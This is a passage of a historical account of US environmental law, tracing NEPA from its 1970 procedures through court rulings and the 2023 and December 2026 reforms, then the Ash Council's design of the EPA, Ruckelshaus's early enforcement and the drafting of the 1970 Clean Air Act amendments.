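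The act does not mention drafts or a public comment period. The Council on Environmental Quality, which the act created in the Executive Office of the President, added both. The Council also developed a way of sorting actions so that agencies would not have to write a full environmental impact statement for every minor project. Routine actions that an agency has found harmless as a class get a "categorical exclusion" and need no study. In doubtful cases, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare a full statement.

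NEPA does not prohibit any project. Once an agency has accurately described how a dam will flood a valley, it may build the dam. Some lawyers have argued that the policy goals in the act's opening sections also bind agencies, but the Supreme Court decided in 1978 that the act's demands on agencies were "essentially procedural". Congress had considered stronger versions. The Senate bill gave each person a right to a healthful environment, which the final act reduced to a statement that each person "should enjoy" one. Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland wanted a council with power to delay damaging projects, and House staff proposed one that could issue stop orders, but Congress adopted neither idea. The act also had no citizen-suit clause like the one in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970.

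Agencies nevertheless changed some projects in the first two years. The Coast Guard refused a permit for a highway bridge across San Francisco Bay, partly because the bridge threatened the region's new rapid transit system. In Georgia, planners moved Interstate 75 away from Allatoona Lake after a detailed statement showed what their preferred route would damage. The Interior Secretary removed several sites near wildlife refuges from a sale of oil leases off Louisiana. The Council picked these examples for its annual report, and it had reason to present the act as a success.

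### Calvert Cliffs and the Council's rules

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed nuclear power plants, had considered only radiation before NEPA. Its new rules formally complied with the act by having staff write an environmental statement for the file, but the licensing board did not have to consider the statement unless somebody raised an objection. If a state certified that a plant met water quality standards, the AEC treated questions about the water as closed. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay, sued the AEC.

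In July 1971 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which hears many challenges to federal agencies, ruled against the AEC. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that Congress "did not intend the Act to be such a paper tiger". An agency had to weigh environmental effects itself, rather than leave that to another agency, and record enough evidence for outsiders to do the same. If it did not, the courts had a duty to reverse its decision. The AEC rewrote its rules instead of appealing.

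The ruling could have this effect because of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people harmed by a federal decision ask a court to set it aside if the agency broke the law in making it. After Calvert Cliffs, a missing or careless impact statement counted as breaking the law. A judge could return the decision to the agency, cancel the approval (which lawyers call vacating it), or issue an injunction to stop the work. The agency could still write a better statement and approve the same project. But a builder with borrowed money and idle machinery might not be able to wait, and opponents could use the delay to organize or bargain for changes.

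"We got sued a lot and we lost a lot," Whitaker recalled. Nixon had begun to turn against the act even before the ruling. In March 1971 he complained on a White House tape that the law demanded an environmental statement on the proposed Alaska oil pipeline but no economic statement listing the reasons to build it. By 1974 his staff had drafted a proposal to suspend NEPA for five years. Jackson himself favored limiting NEPA challenges during the oil crisis to let the pipeline go ahead. Congress did exempt the pipeline from further review, and over the next decades, under both parties, it made exceptions for border walls, grazing and some transport projects. It did not significantly amend the act itself until 2023.

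The Council's role was less visible. In April 1970 it issued interim guidelines for agencies, prepared in consultation with Jackson's and Dingell's staffs. President Jimmy Carter ordered it in 1977 to issue binding regulations, and the ones it published in 1978 governed impact statements for more than forty years with few changes. Agencies and courts treated them as law, although the Council's power to make rules came only from Carter's executive order and not from NEPA.

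### A railway in Utah

The Uinta Basin in northeastern Utah produces a waxy crude oil that companies have to truck out over the mountains. Seven Utah counties formed a coalition to promote a railway of about 88 miles that would connect the basin to the national network. In 2020 the coalition applied for approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses new railways.

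Because the license was a major federal action with significant effects, the Board had to prepare an impact statement. It published a draft in October 2020, took comments, and finished the statement in August 2021. The statement was more than 3,600 pages long and covered streams, wetlands, wildlife and land use along several possible routes. The Board also acknowledged that the railway would lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere, mainly on the Gulf Coast, but it did not study those effects in depth because it regulated neither activity. It approved the line in December 2021 after concluding that the economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm.

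Eagle County, Colorado, then sued, along with several environmental groups. Oil trains leaving Utah would run through the county beside the Colorado River. Nobody argued that NEPA prohibited the railway. In August 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Board should have looked harder at the drilling and the refining in its 3,600-page review. The court vacated the approval and sent the case back to the Board, and the coalition appealed to the Supreme Court.

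### Length, delay and lawsuits

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that fewer than 1 percent of NEPA reviews were environmental impact statements and about 95 percent were categorical exclusions. Agencies published roughly 200 final impact statements in 2012. Opponents filed 94 NEPA lawsuits in 2011, down from an average of 129 a year between 2001 and 2008, and the government won most of them. These counts are old, and the auditors said agencies kept poor records.

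More is known about the length of the statements and the time they take to prepare. Daniels and colleagues quote figures that the first Trump administration published to support its attempt to shorten the statements. The page counts cover final statements from 2013 to 2017.

| Final impact statements | Lowest quarter | Median | Mean | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in pages | 299 or fewer | 445 | 669 | 729 or more |
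| Years to complete | Under 2.2 | 3.6 | Over 4.5 | Over 6 |

Politicians usually cite the average length and duration of reviews, but a few enormous documents raise those averages. The Associated Press' *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews* (2025) reported a study in which reviews often came to nearly 600 pages and took nearly five years. The typical final environmental impact statement of 2013 to 2017 was 445 pages, about a third shorter than the mean, and took three and a half years. That is still a lot for a requirement that takes up less than a page of the statute.

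Critics hold the courts partly responsible for slow environmental reviews. They argue that because a judge may cancel a permit if an agency overlooked something, the agency's lawyers want everything in the environmental impact statement, and each addition takes time. Lenders also worry about lawsuits that may never come. Opponents of most projects had six years to sue, and although they usually sued early, *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026), a briefing for developers by the law firm Cox, Castle & Nicholson, describes the lingering uncertainty this long deadline created for financing. The critics now include supporters of clean energy, who need permits for transmission lines and solar farms. By 2025 Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee accepted that the process had become unwieldy.

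Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on that committee, replied that a review is a way "to prevent costly, harmful mistakes" and that weakening it would not fix the real causes of delay. The available figures do not settle the matter, because they measure how long a review lasted, not how much time it added. While a review is under way, an agency may also be waiting for another permit, money from Congress, or an applicant who has changed the design. Nobody has good figures on how many bad projects agencies dropped because they would have had to describe them in public. The low number of lawsuits helps the defenders' case only a little, since critics object mostly to what agencies do to avoid being sued.

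### The 2023 amendments and the end of the Council's regulations

Congress made its first substantial change to NEPA in a deal over the federal debt limit, which President Joe Biden signed on 3 June 2023. The amendments narrowed "major federal action" to actions under "substantial" federal control and excluded many loans and grants, among other things. Agencies now had to study only reasonably foreseeable effects and feasible alternatives. They had one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an impact statement, which could be no longer than 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project.

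The deadlines and page limits came from regulations that the Council adopted in 2020 under President Donald Trump. Daniels and colleagues (2021) called the limits unreasonable and expected the Biden administration to reverse the worst of Trump's changes. The administration reversed several of his other changes in 2022, according to Mondaq's *Top 10 Changes In The Debt Ceiling Deal's NEPA Reforms*, but in 2023 Biden signed the limits into law. Mondaq's *Congress Streamlines NEPA As Part Of Debt Ceiling Package* predicted a modest effect, because much of the law put existing practice into statute and it did not address every cause of delay.

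In November 2024, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the Council had never had the power to issue binding regulations. They reasoned that Congress had not given it that power and an executive order could not. The case, *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*, concerned sightseeing flights over national parks near San Francisco. Neither side had questioned the Council's authority, and other judges of the same court later observed that the panel had not needed to decide the point.

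On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to rescind its NEPA regulations and offer nonbinding guidance instead, as the Washington Examiner's *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects* reported. The regulations had been in place for most of NEPA's history. The Council withdrew them that April and made the withdrawal final in January 2026, and agencies have since written their own procedures. The statute itself, which Trump could not repeal by order, stayed in force.

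### The Supreme Court's railway decision

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 0 for the Utah railway in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, with Justice Neil Gorsuch taking no part. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of the eight that the Board did not have to study drilling and refining, because they were separate projects that it did not regulate.

The rest of his opinion matters more for other projects. He told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail an impact statement needs and which effects it covers. He added that a flaw in a statement does not by itself require a court to vacate the approval. The remaining three justices reached the same result on a narrower ground. They reasoned that the Board did not need to study what people would do with the oil, because it could not lawfully have refused the railway for that reason.

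*Calvert Cliffs* had required judges to enforce the act rigorously. After *Seven County*, judges still had to check that an agency had prepared a statement and made reasonable choices in it, but they had less reason to intervene when they would have chosen differently. The litigation over the railway took nearly three and a half years, about twice as long as the Board had taken to rule on the application.

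### The act of December 2026

Four senators, two from each party, released the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 to 33. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) gives 63 to 32, but its breakdown of 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and one independent adds up to 62. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176. Forty-six House Democrats voted for it and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Trump signed it on 3 December.

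| | Before June 2023 | From June 2023 | From December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Major actions under federal control | Major actions under substantial federal control | A longer list of exclusions |
| Deadline for an impact statement | None in the statute | Two years | Two years, with extensions only if the project's sponsor agrees |
| Time to sue | Usually six years | Usually six years | 150 days |
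| Who may sue | People the action harms | People the action harms | People who allege direct harm and raised the issue in detailed comments |
| First court | Usually a district court | Usually a district court | A court of appeals |
| Remedy for a faulty statement | Court may vacate the approval or stop the work | The same | Agency corrects the fault within 180 days; the approval stands |

The new exclusions cover Army Corps of Engineers water projects costing less than $50 million, most maintenance of existing pipelines, and federal loans and grants to private parties where the government does not exercise substantial control over the money. A state or tribal review may replace the federal one if it serves a similar purpose. When an agency writes an impact statement, Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) notes that the alternatives must now fit the sponsor's goals. This weakens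 the part of the statement that had been most useful to opponents. An agency reviewing a gas pipeline, for example, will have less reason to consider whether the region could meet its needs without one.

The Council's old regulations also required agencies to take comments on draft statements, and the 2026 act does not restore that duty. People may comment for up to 75 days when the agency announces that it will prepare a statement. But anyone who wants to sue later must have raised the problem in detail during a comment period, if the agency offered one. A county that finds a mistake in the finished statement may never have had a proper chance to object to it.

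The act also lets sponsors sue agencies that miss their deadlines, and late agencies face penalties that include restrictions on staff travel. Congress did not restore the Council's power to write binding rules, but it did let the Council's chair, whom the President appoints, settle disputes between agencies, and no court may review those decisions.

The limits on remedies go furthest. A court that finds a statement faulty can send it back to the agency, but construction may continue in the meantime. Opponents can get a preliminary injunction only by showing that the project probably violates a law other than NEPA or the historic preservation act. Had these rules applied in 2023, Eagle County would still have won in the D.C. Circuit, but the railway would have kept its license while the Board corrected the statement. Lawyers at Cox, Castle & Nicholson consider the ban on vacating approvals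 a bigger change than the limit on injunctions because, they note, judges already rarely issued injunctions on NEPA grounds alone. They expect opponents to turn to the Endangered Species Act instead.

Separate provisions generally bar agencies from revoking or reopening a private project's federal permits once it has all of them, with exceptions for matters such as fraud, serious violations and urgent harm. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* explains that a sponsor who proves bad faith can recover between 25 and 50 percent of certain construction costs. Supporters of wind and solar wanted permits protected because the Trump administration had tried to stop projects that already held them. The same protection applies to oil and gas projects that the administration approves before it leaves office.

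That bargain split the environmental movement. Labor unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups backed the bill, while many environmental groups and tribes opposed it. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists said in KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) that each camp is betting its own projects will gain more once building gets easier. Supporters cite forecasts of much more solar and wind power by 2035, but those forecasts depend on whether federal officials grant the permits. Some Democrats wanted to wait until January, when their party would control both houses. Even then, they may find the act hard to change, because Trump could veto any amendment.

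Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, called what remained of NEPA "toothless" in KSUT's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). Whitaker had described the bill Nixon signed in almost the same words, but he was wrong because a court read more into it than he had. A court would find it harder to do that now, since Congress has specified how much deference judges owe the agencies and what they may do about a violation.

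NEPA remains law after nearly fifty-seven years, and agencies will keep publishing impact statements, though for fewer projects. Its capacity is harder to judge, because most of the people who carry it out work in other agencies and the Council has only a small staff. The Council has also lost the regulations through which it directed their work. The act has been weakened most in its power to compel agencies. From 1971 an agency that neglected its impact statement risked losing the project, but since December 2026 the risk in most cases has been having to write the missing part while construction continues.

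## How the Environmental Protection Agency was assembled

NEPA gave the government new duties and very few people to carry them out. The EPA, by contrast, opened on 2 December 1970 with more than 5,600 employees and a budget of $1.4 billion, but no law of its own. Nixon had assembled it from existing offices, each of which brought its staff, its money and the laws it already administered. The opening attracted little notice. In a press release for its twentieth anniversary, the agency recalled that *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* had run only brief articles, far inside the paper (EPA, 1990).

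### From a department of natural resources to a separate agency

Nixon's advisers on the Ash Council were mainly businessmen. Its chairman, Roy Ash, ran Litton Industries, a large government contractor. The members wanted fewer agencies reporting directly to the President, so they first leaned toward combining the environmental, energy and land programs in one cabinet department, presumably an enlarged Department of the Interior.

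Douglas Costle, a lawyer on the Council's staff who later headed the EPA, was convinced that this would fail. In EPA's *Douglas M. Costle* (2001), an oral history, he explained that a President could not create a cabinet department by reorganization plan. It would take a bill, which interest groups would tear to pieces in Congress.

The staff then had to brief the cabinet members whose programs were at stake. Each asked for the new body to be placed in his own department. Even the Army asked for it, arguing that its Corps of Engineers needed a new mission. Russell Train, whom Nixon had just made chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, was the first to argue that the body should be independent. He thought the public would not see anything less as a serious response.

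Ash considered a coordinating council but dropped the idea. Costle explained that everybody in Washington wants to coordinate and nobody wants to be coordinated. The members did not seriously consider a commission like the Federal Trade Commission, because such bodies answered to Congress as much as to the President. The EPA instead got a single administrator, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss.

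### The memo of 29 April 1970

The Ash Council (1970) sent Nixon its recommendation in a memo dated a week after Earth Day, though *The Birth of EPA* (Lewis, 1985) puts it a week before. The Council proposed an "Environmental Protection Administration", arguing mainly that standards should be set "outside the agencies whose interests may affect those standards". It reasoned that nearly every department affects the environment, and each has a job of its own that colors its judgment. If the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set the standards, it might put health first in a decision about highways or housing. Interior might favor natural resources over the farmer or the city dweller.

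Two existing federal agencies had conflicting duties. The Department of Agriculture decided which pesticides companies could sell while promoting the farming that used them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power and also limited the radiation that nuclear plants could release.

The Council considered creating a small office in the Executive Office of the President that could set standards impartially, but rejected the idea because the office would have lacked "the manpower and money" to give its decisions any force. An agency needs research to know that its standards are sound, monitoring to know whether they work, and grants and enforcement to get people to comply. For this reason, the EPA began as a large operating agency instead of an advisory one.

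The other argument was that pollution moves between air, water and land. A factory that filters its smoke is left with solid waste that may foul land or water, so separate air, water and waste programs can each succeed by passing the problem to another. Nixon's message to Congress on 9 July repeated whole paragraphs of the memo on this point. He admitted that in proposing a new independent agency he was "making an exception to one of my own principles".

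Nixon did not follow all of the Ash Council's advice. Its members wanted the EPA to absorb the Council on Environmental Quality, but Nixon kept that council separate and moved only its authority to study ecological systems to the EPA. The Ash Council had also split over whether to include the Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA), which contained the Weather Bureau. Adding ESSA would have raised the EPA's staff from about 6,000 to 13,150. All the members agreed that the deciding factor was political, namely whether the new agency needed the extra size to be visible. Nixon instead made ESSA the core of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, in the Department of Commerce.

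William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, doubted that Nixon cared much about pollution. In EPA's *William D. Ruckelshaus* (1993) he recalled that Nixon connected environmentalists with the antiwar movement and never asked him whether the air was hurting people. He thought public outrage had forced Nixon to act, which he considered a perfectly good way for a democracy to work. Ruckelshaus was not a neutral witness, since he had left the administration in 1973 rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, but Nixon's complaints about NEPA on the White House tapes are consistent with his account.

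### Why Congress let the plan through

A reorganization plan could create a new agency and move powers that Congress had already granted into it, but it could not add powers. Congress had sixty days of session to object, a period that ended at the start of October. Members could not amend the plan, so anyone who disliked one part had to persuade a majority of the House or the Senate to reject all of it.

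The White House took care to avoid provoking opposition to the plan. Chuck Elkins, a budget examiner who worked out the details with Costle, described the strategy in the EPA Alumni Association's *Behind the Scenes at the Creation of EPA*. Officials presented the plan as a way to run existing programs better, and their press release did not mention stronger regulation. Nixon's proposals for tougher air and water laws went separately to other committees. Elkins was not sure why industry stayed out of the fight, but he noted that the programs in the plan had little power over it at the time.

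Muskie, who might have opposed the plan as a likely rival for the presidency, told Costle that he would probably criticize the agency's budget but would help get it through. Subcommittees of both houses held hearings in July and August. According to the official history *An Agency For The Environment*, only John Dingell offered a serious alternative, a cabinet-level Department of Environmental Quality. He also asked why the plan omitted water and sewer programs in two other departments. Both subcommittees approved the plan in late September, and neither house passed a resolution against it, as EBSCO notes.

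The main opposition came from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the nuclear industry, so Elkins had to write a transfer that they would tolerate. He had no statute to cite, because the AEC insisted that none specifically gave it the power to set environmental standards. He instead defined the power by the office that exercised it and the place where it applied. The EPA would set radiation limits for the general environment outside a plant's boundary, and the AEC would keep its authority inside. The AEC still disliked this, because reducing what leaves a plant requires changing what happens in it. Years later, the AEC's successor asked the White House to undo the transfer. Elkins, by then a senior EPA official, reminded those at the meeting that the AEC had agreed to the wording, and the EPA kept the power.

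In 1983, *INS v. Chadha* cast doubt on all reorganization plans, including the one that created the EPA. A company facing an EPA order could argue that the agency had never validly received its powers. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 1984, when it ruled that a 1978 plan had not properly given the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission the power to enforce the law against age discrimination.

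The EPA was less exposed, because by then most of its powers came from statutes that named its administrator. In August 1983, two months after *Chadha*, Congress also treated the 1970 plan as ordinary law by amending its sections on the agency's senior officials, as the U.S. Code shows. In October 1984 Congress ratified all the earlier plans, which removed the remaining doubt.

### What moved and what stayed behind

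The Ash Council's memo gives the size of the main units in the last year before the move to the EPA. Only parts of the third unit moved.

| Unit | From | Main work | Spending, fiscal 1970 ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Water Quality Administration | Interior | Sewage plant grants, research, water standards | 258.0 | 2,290 |
| National Air Pollution Control Administration | HEW | Research, monitoring, car emission standards | 81.4 | 1,020 |
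| Environmental Control Administration | HEW | Solid waste, drinking water, radiation | 51.4 | 1,865 |
| Pesticides registration | Agriculture | Licensing pesticides for sale | 4.3 | 286 |
| Pesticides standards and research | Food and Drug Administration, HEW | Limits on residues in food | 3.5 | 82 |
| Radiation standards | AEC | Limits on releases | 0.5 | 20 |

The EPA also took over the functions of the Federal Radiation Council, which the plan abolished, and a laboratory at Gulf Breeze, Florida, where Interior had studied the effects of pesticides on fish.

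Lewis puts the EPA's opening-day staff at 5,650, and Elkins puts it at 5,800. In Elkins's budget sheet, the water program had $1.2 billion of the $1.4 billion total, largely because Nixon was expanding grants for city sewage plants. That left about $200 million for everything else, so the EPA of 1970 was a large grant program with several small regulatory and research programs.

Officials left much of what HEW classified as environmental out of the new agency. HEW kept its grants for killing rats in cities. It also kept occupational health, even though that program dealt with many of the same chemicals as the new agency, because workplaces would need a different kind of regulation. Officials excluded microwave ovens and other consumer products that emit radiation because these seemed too far from the agency's purpose. The Food and Drug Administration kept responsibility for removing contaminated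 food from the market because it already had inspectors in the field. The Interior Department kept parks and wildlife.

Nixon gave a practical reason for stopping there. He wanted to proceed a step at a time and avoid what he called "organizational indigestion".

### What the EPA inherited

The plan transferred people, property, records and unspent money along with the legal powers, so the programs could keep running. Elkins and his colleagues brought over several strong laboratories, but left the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences in HEW. Some officials had argued that the agency could do without laboratories.

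Elkins also fought the budget office over the commissioned officers of the Public Health Service, who had their own personnel system and could retire after twenty years. The budget office did not want that system in a new agency, but Elkins argued that these officers ran the air and drinking water programs and that losing them would be disastrous. He won, and many of the officers stayed until they retired. When HEW's radiation staff had to be divided, the head of the program and his deputy took turns choosing people.

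Inheriting existing programs helped the EPA within months. The new Clean Air Act required the agency to issue national air quality standards in the spring of 1971. HEW's air staff had already prepared the supporting documents, a stack six feet high, which Ruckelshaus received three or four days before the deadline. A newly hired staff could not have produced them in time. But the EPA also inherited the old programs' weaknesses. In *Environmental Regulation*, Ruckelshaus (1988) wrote that the science behind those first standards had been thin.

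Money for sewage plants and state programs gave cities and states a practical interest in the agency, even when they resented its orders. The agency set up ten regional offices to replace the separate, overlapping regions for air, water and waste. Regional staff collected evidence, dealt with state officials and referred cases for prosecution.

Ruckelshaus could hire 2,000 more people, and tens of thousands applied. When he returned to run the agency in 1983, he asked staff audiences in each region who had been there from the beginning, and sometimes as many as two-thirds stood up. Their experience was a considerable asset to an agency whose administration had been in turmoil.

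### Ruckelshaus as an enforcer

William Ruckelshaus became the EPA's first administrator partly through a leak to *Newsweek*. As a young state lawyer in Indiana, he had sampled streams full of dead fish with an engineer named Jerry Hansler. In 1970 Hansler got a friend at the magazine to print Ruckelshaus's name as a candidate. After two other people turned the job down, Attorney General John Mitchell recommended Ruckelshaus to Nixon, who announced the nomination on 9 November.

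His experience in Indiana also led him to believe that national enforcement would solve most of the problem, because companies he pressed there could threaten to move to states with laxer rules. He wanted the EPA's goals to fall somewhere between those of NASA, which had no clear next goal after reaching the moon, and those of the Office of Economic Opportunity, whose goal of reducing poverty was so broad that it could not show progress.

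Ruckelshaus first wanted to establish the EPA's credibility. He announced in a press release, reprinted as Ruckelshaus (1970), in *EPA's First Administrator on the Establishment of EPA*, that the EPA had "no obligation to promote agriculture or commerce". He had already acted on this on 11 December, a week after taking his oath, when he told a meeting of big-city mayors in Atlanta that the EPA was serving notices on Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland, which had fallen years behind on promises to stop polluting their rivers. The cities had 180 days to comply before the government could take them to court. Ruckelshaus later described these notices as lawsuits, but Williams (1993), in *The Guardian*, a history the EPA published, shows they were formal warnings.

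The mayors protested that the federal government had not given them enough money for treatment plants. Ruckelshaus replied that their duty to stop polluting did not depend on a grant. Carl Stokes, the mayor of Cleveland, accused him of singling out cities run by Democrats.

Ruckelshaus turned next to companies. In January 1971 he rejected Union Carbide's timetable for reducing sulfur pollution from its plant at Marietta, Ohio, and the company threatened to lay off 625 workers. The two sides reached a compromise that saved the jobs, and by April 1972 the plant had cut its sulfur emissions by 70 percent, according to Lewis.

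Strong water legislation did not yet exist, so the EPA's lawyers revived an 1899 law against dumping refuse in navigable waters. They stretched it to count hot water from power stations as refuse. In its first year the agency referred 152 pollution cases to the Justice Department, most of them about water.

The Armco Steel case was the EPA's hardest test. In September 1971 a federal judge found that the company was releasing more than half a ton of toxic chemicals, mostly cyanides and phenols, into the Houston Ship Channel every day, and ordered it to stop. Armco's president wrote to Nixon, and the company warned that 300 people would lose their jobs. A White House aide pressed the EPA to propose a sixty-day delay. John Quarles, the EPA's head of enforcement, telephoned his regional staff with another White House aide listening, and they said Armco had planned the layoffs before the EPA acted.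 The White House still wanted a compromise until *The Washington Star* reported that Armco had contributed to Nixon's campaign. Armco then agreed to install proven treatment technology. The regional staff's information helped the EPA hold out, but the newspaper story seems to have decided the outcome.

Ruckelshaus, Elkins and Williams all believed that this early firmness established the agency. Elkins also suggested that Congress gave the EPA new powers because it had behaved responsibly. That may have helped with the laws of 1972 and after, but it cannot explain the Clean Air Act amendments, which both houses had passed in some form before the agency opened. But many state regulators, who had worked for years without public support, took the EPA's existence as a criticism of them. Within about three months, Ruckelshaus had begun to doubt that standards and mild coercion would be enough,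 because nobody knew the effects of many pollutants at low levels or what it would cost to control them.

### The costs of this form

Congress has never passed a single act that sets out the EPA's overall mission and gives it general authority over pollution. Nixon's plan mainly lists functions from older laws. The agency can regulate only where a particular statute allows it, so its lawyers had to argue in 1971 that hot water counted as refuse. Congress can strengthen one program and neglect another, and the agency's staff cannot freely shift effort to the greatest dangers.

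The separate laws also kept the EPA from treating the environment as a whole. The Ash Council had wanted the agency organized by function, with separate offices for research, standards and enforcement. Costle, who had supported the idea, concluded that it was impractical on the first day. Different House committees oversaw air and water, and each chairman wanted to see a program he recognized. Ruckelshaus planned to make the change in three phases. He first kept the five old programs under their own commissioners, and in April 1971 he grouped them under two assistant administrators. He never carried out the third phase, which would have abolished the programs. They later separated again, each with its own assistant administrator. Elkins said in 2013 that they still operated fairly independently, although coordination had been the main argument for creating the agency.

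Ruckelshaus reported to fifteen committees in the House alone. He asked the chairmen to consolidate oversight, and each agreed on the condition that he would be the chairman in charge. By the early 1990s, Ruckelshaus estimated that about fifty committees in Congress oversaw the EPA. They could all assign it work, but most did not control its budget, so it regularly received more duties than it could pay for.

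The division may have helped protect the EPA. Each program had its own law, committee and beneficiaries, so an opponent who wanted to dismantle the agency would have to overcome several sets of defenders. In the early years, though, much of the pressure came from inside the government. After the first air quality standards angered industry in 1971, Nixon's staff set up a "Quality of Life" review that in effect required the EPA to clear its actions with the White House budget office, even though Nixon had promised Ruckelshaus the complete support of the White House at his swearing-in. The administrator's strongest protection was a statute that set out his duties and deadlines, and the first of these was the air law Nixon signed four weeks after the agency opened.

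## How the Clean Air Act amendments became so strict

The Clean Air Act amendments of 31 December 1970 required carmakers to cut two of the main pollutants from cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, though none of them had a proven way to do it. The law gave the EPA deadlines, some as short as thirty days, and let any citizen sue the agency for missing them. Muskie's bill of 4 March had aimed only to "clarify and slightly expand" existing federal powers. Nixon wanted a weaker law throughout, and Muskie had spent years arguing against one of the final law's main features.

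### Why carmakers wanted a federal standard

The car industry's own conduct helped make the amendments strict. In 1952 Arie Haagen-Smit, a scientist at the California Institute of Technology, found that the haze over Los Angeles formed in the air when sunlight acted on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from cars, refineries and other sources. In 1960 California created a board to test emission controls. The state required a pollution valve on new cars from 1963 and set the country's first tailpipe limits in 1966.

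If five more states had followed, each with its own limit, test and starting date, a manufacturer would have had to build several versions of the same engine and track where it shipped each one. According to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, this was why carmakers had accepted federal limits by 1965, although steel and chemical companies had defended states' rights against federal regulators only two years earlier. The laws of 1965 and 1967 gave carmakers most of what they wanted by applying federal limits everywhere except California, which could keep stricter ones.

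The drawback was that one vote in Congress could now tighten the limit for the whole country. The companies were also in a poor position to argue, because in September 1969 they had settled a federal antitrust suit accusing them of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls. Ruckelshaus later recalled that Muskie was convinced the companies had lied to him about their voluntary progress on pollution.

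### February to June 1970

*The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, reconstructs the bill's progress from committee transcripts, White House memos and interviews. Nixon acted first, with a message on 10 February that contained thirty-seven environmental proposals. Eight days later, twenty-nine Republican senators and four Democrats introduced his air bill. It would have let the Secretary of HEW set national air quality standards, and it also proposed federal emission limits for factories and power plants.

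Muskie had opposed both ideas. In 1968 he had told a meeting of members of both houses that Congress "ought to avoid the straitjacket of Federal standards". He worried that a national standard would be only as strict as the most reluctant state could accept, and so too weak to protect people's health. His own bill of 4 March therefore kept most of the responsibility with the states.

Nixon did not intend to compete for long. He told his adviser John Whitaker not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because nobody could. He wanted a position between those of Muskie's committee and the more conservative House Public Works Committee, and a clean-up that would not hurt the economy.

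In May, Ralph Nader's organization, which investigated companies and agencies on behalf of consumers, published *Vanishing Air*. The book called Muskie the chief architect of the "disastrous" 1967 act and suggested that he consider resigning as chairman of the subcommittee on air and water pollution. This hurt Muskie, who hoped to run for President on his record of fighting pollution. His staff director, Leon Billings, organized the reply.

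The House passed its bill in June. It followed Nixon's proposals but was tougher in places. For example, the administration would have given the Secretary six months to set air quality standards, and the House gave him thirty days. Some members also tried to add a 1975 deadline for cleaner cars, when the administration was aiming for 1980, but they lost narrowly.

### The subcommittee's summer

Most of what was new in the act came from Muskie's subcommittee, which met behind closed doors through the summer.

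Muskie's December 1969 bill had required standards to be technically feasible. He removed that requirement, arguing that Congress should decide what health required and leave industry to work out how to achieve it. He also gave up his objection to national standards. A standard based on health alone had to be the same everywhere, because otherwise the government would seem to value some people's lungs more than others'.

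Thomas Eagleton, a Democrat from Missouri, pressed for fixed deadlines. Without them, he said, the work might drag on into the 1990s or 2000. He told his colleagues that Congress might amend the deadlines in "two or three or four years". Howard Baker, the Tennessee Republican who worked most closely with Muskie, said that a deadline in the statute would protect the Secretary of HEW from lobbyists asking him for another year.

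Baker also had great faith in American engineers and dismissed doubts about whether the industry could comply. Some people inside the industry agreed with him. During one difficult meeting with the carmakers, a General Motors technician followed Jorling to the men's room and told him that the company could build whatever Congress told it to. Anonymous envelopes arrived with internal documents that contradicted the companies' public claims.

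Billings and Jorling, who drafted much of the text, removed adverbs such as "significantly" and changed "may" to "shall" wherever they could, because in their experience officials with discretion either delayed or did nothing. Baker asked what would happen if the agency ignored a "shall". The answer was the citizen suit, an idea promoted by Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Sax had interested Senator Philip Hart of Michigan, Muskie's closest friend in the Senate. Billings recalled that Muskie hated the idea but put it to the subcommittee as a favor to Hart, and Eagleton and Baker took it up.

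Accounts differ on how much credit belongs to the staff. Manheim, in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, concluded from interviews with Billings that the senators largely wrote the law themselves, which was unusual. But the president of General Motors told Billings over dinner that no member of the committee had read the bill. The surviving transcripts show senators arguing in some detail over dates, health and penalties, so Manheim is probably closer to the truth about where the ideas came from. The two staff members had more influence over the wording, which courts later enforced.

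### The conference and the threat of a veto

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in September. During the debate Robert Griffin, a Republican from Michigan, asked Muskie whether the committee had held hearings on the 1975 deadline. Muskie said it had not, though it had heard from the car companies about the general state of their technology. He said that the deadline was based on public health and that the industry could come back to Congress if it could not comply.

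On 17 September Whitaker advised against any public attempt to soften the bill, because he thought the administration would look "too soft on pollution" and probably lose anyway. On 1 October Russell Train urged Nixon to support it. Two days later another aide, Ken Cole, suggested that delaying the bill until after the November elections would give the White House more room, and that losing the bill would hardly matter because it was so bad.

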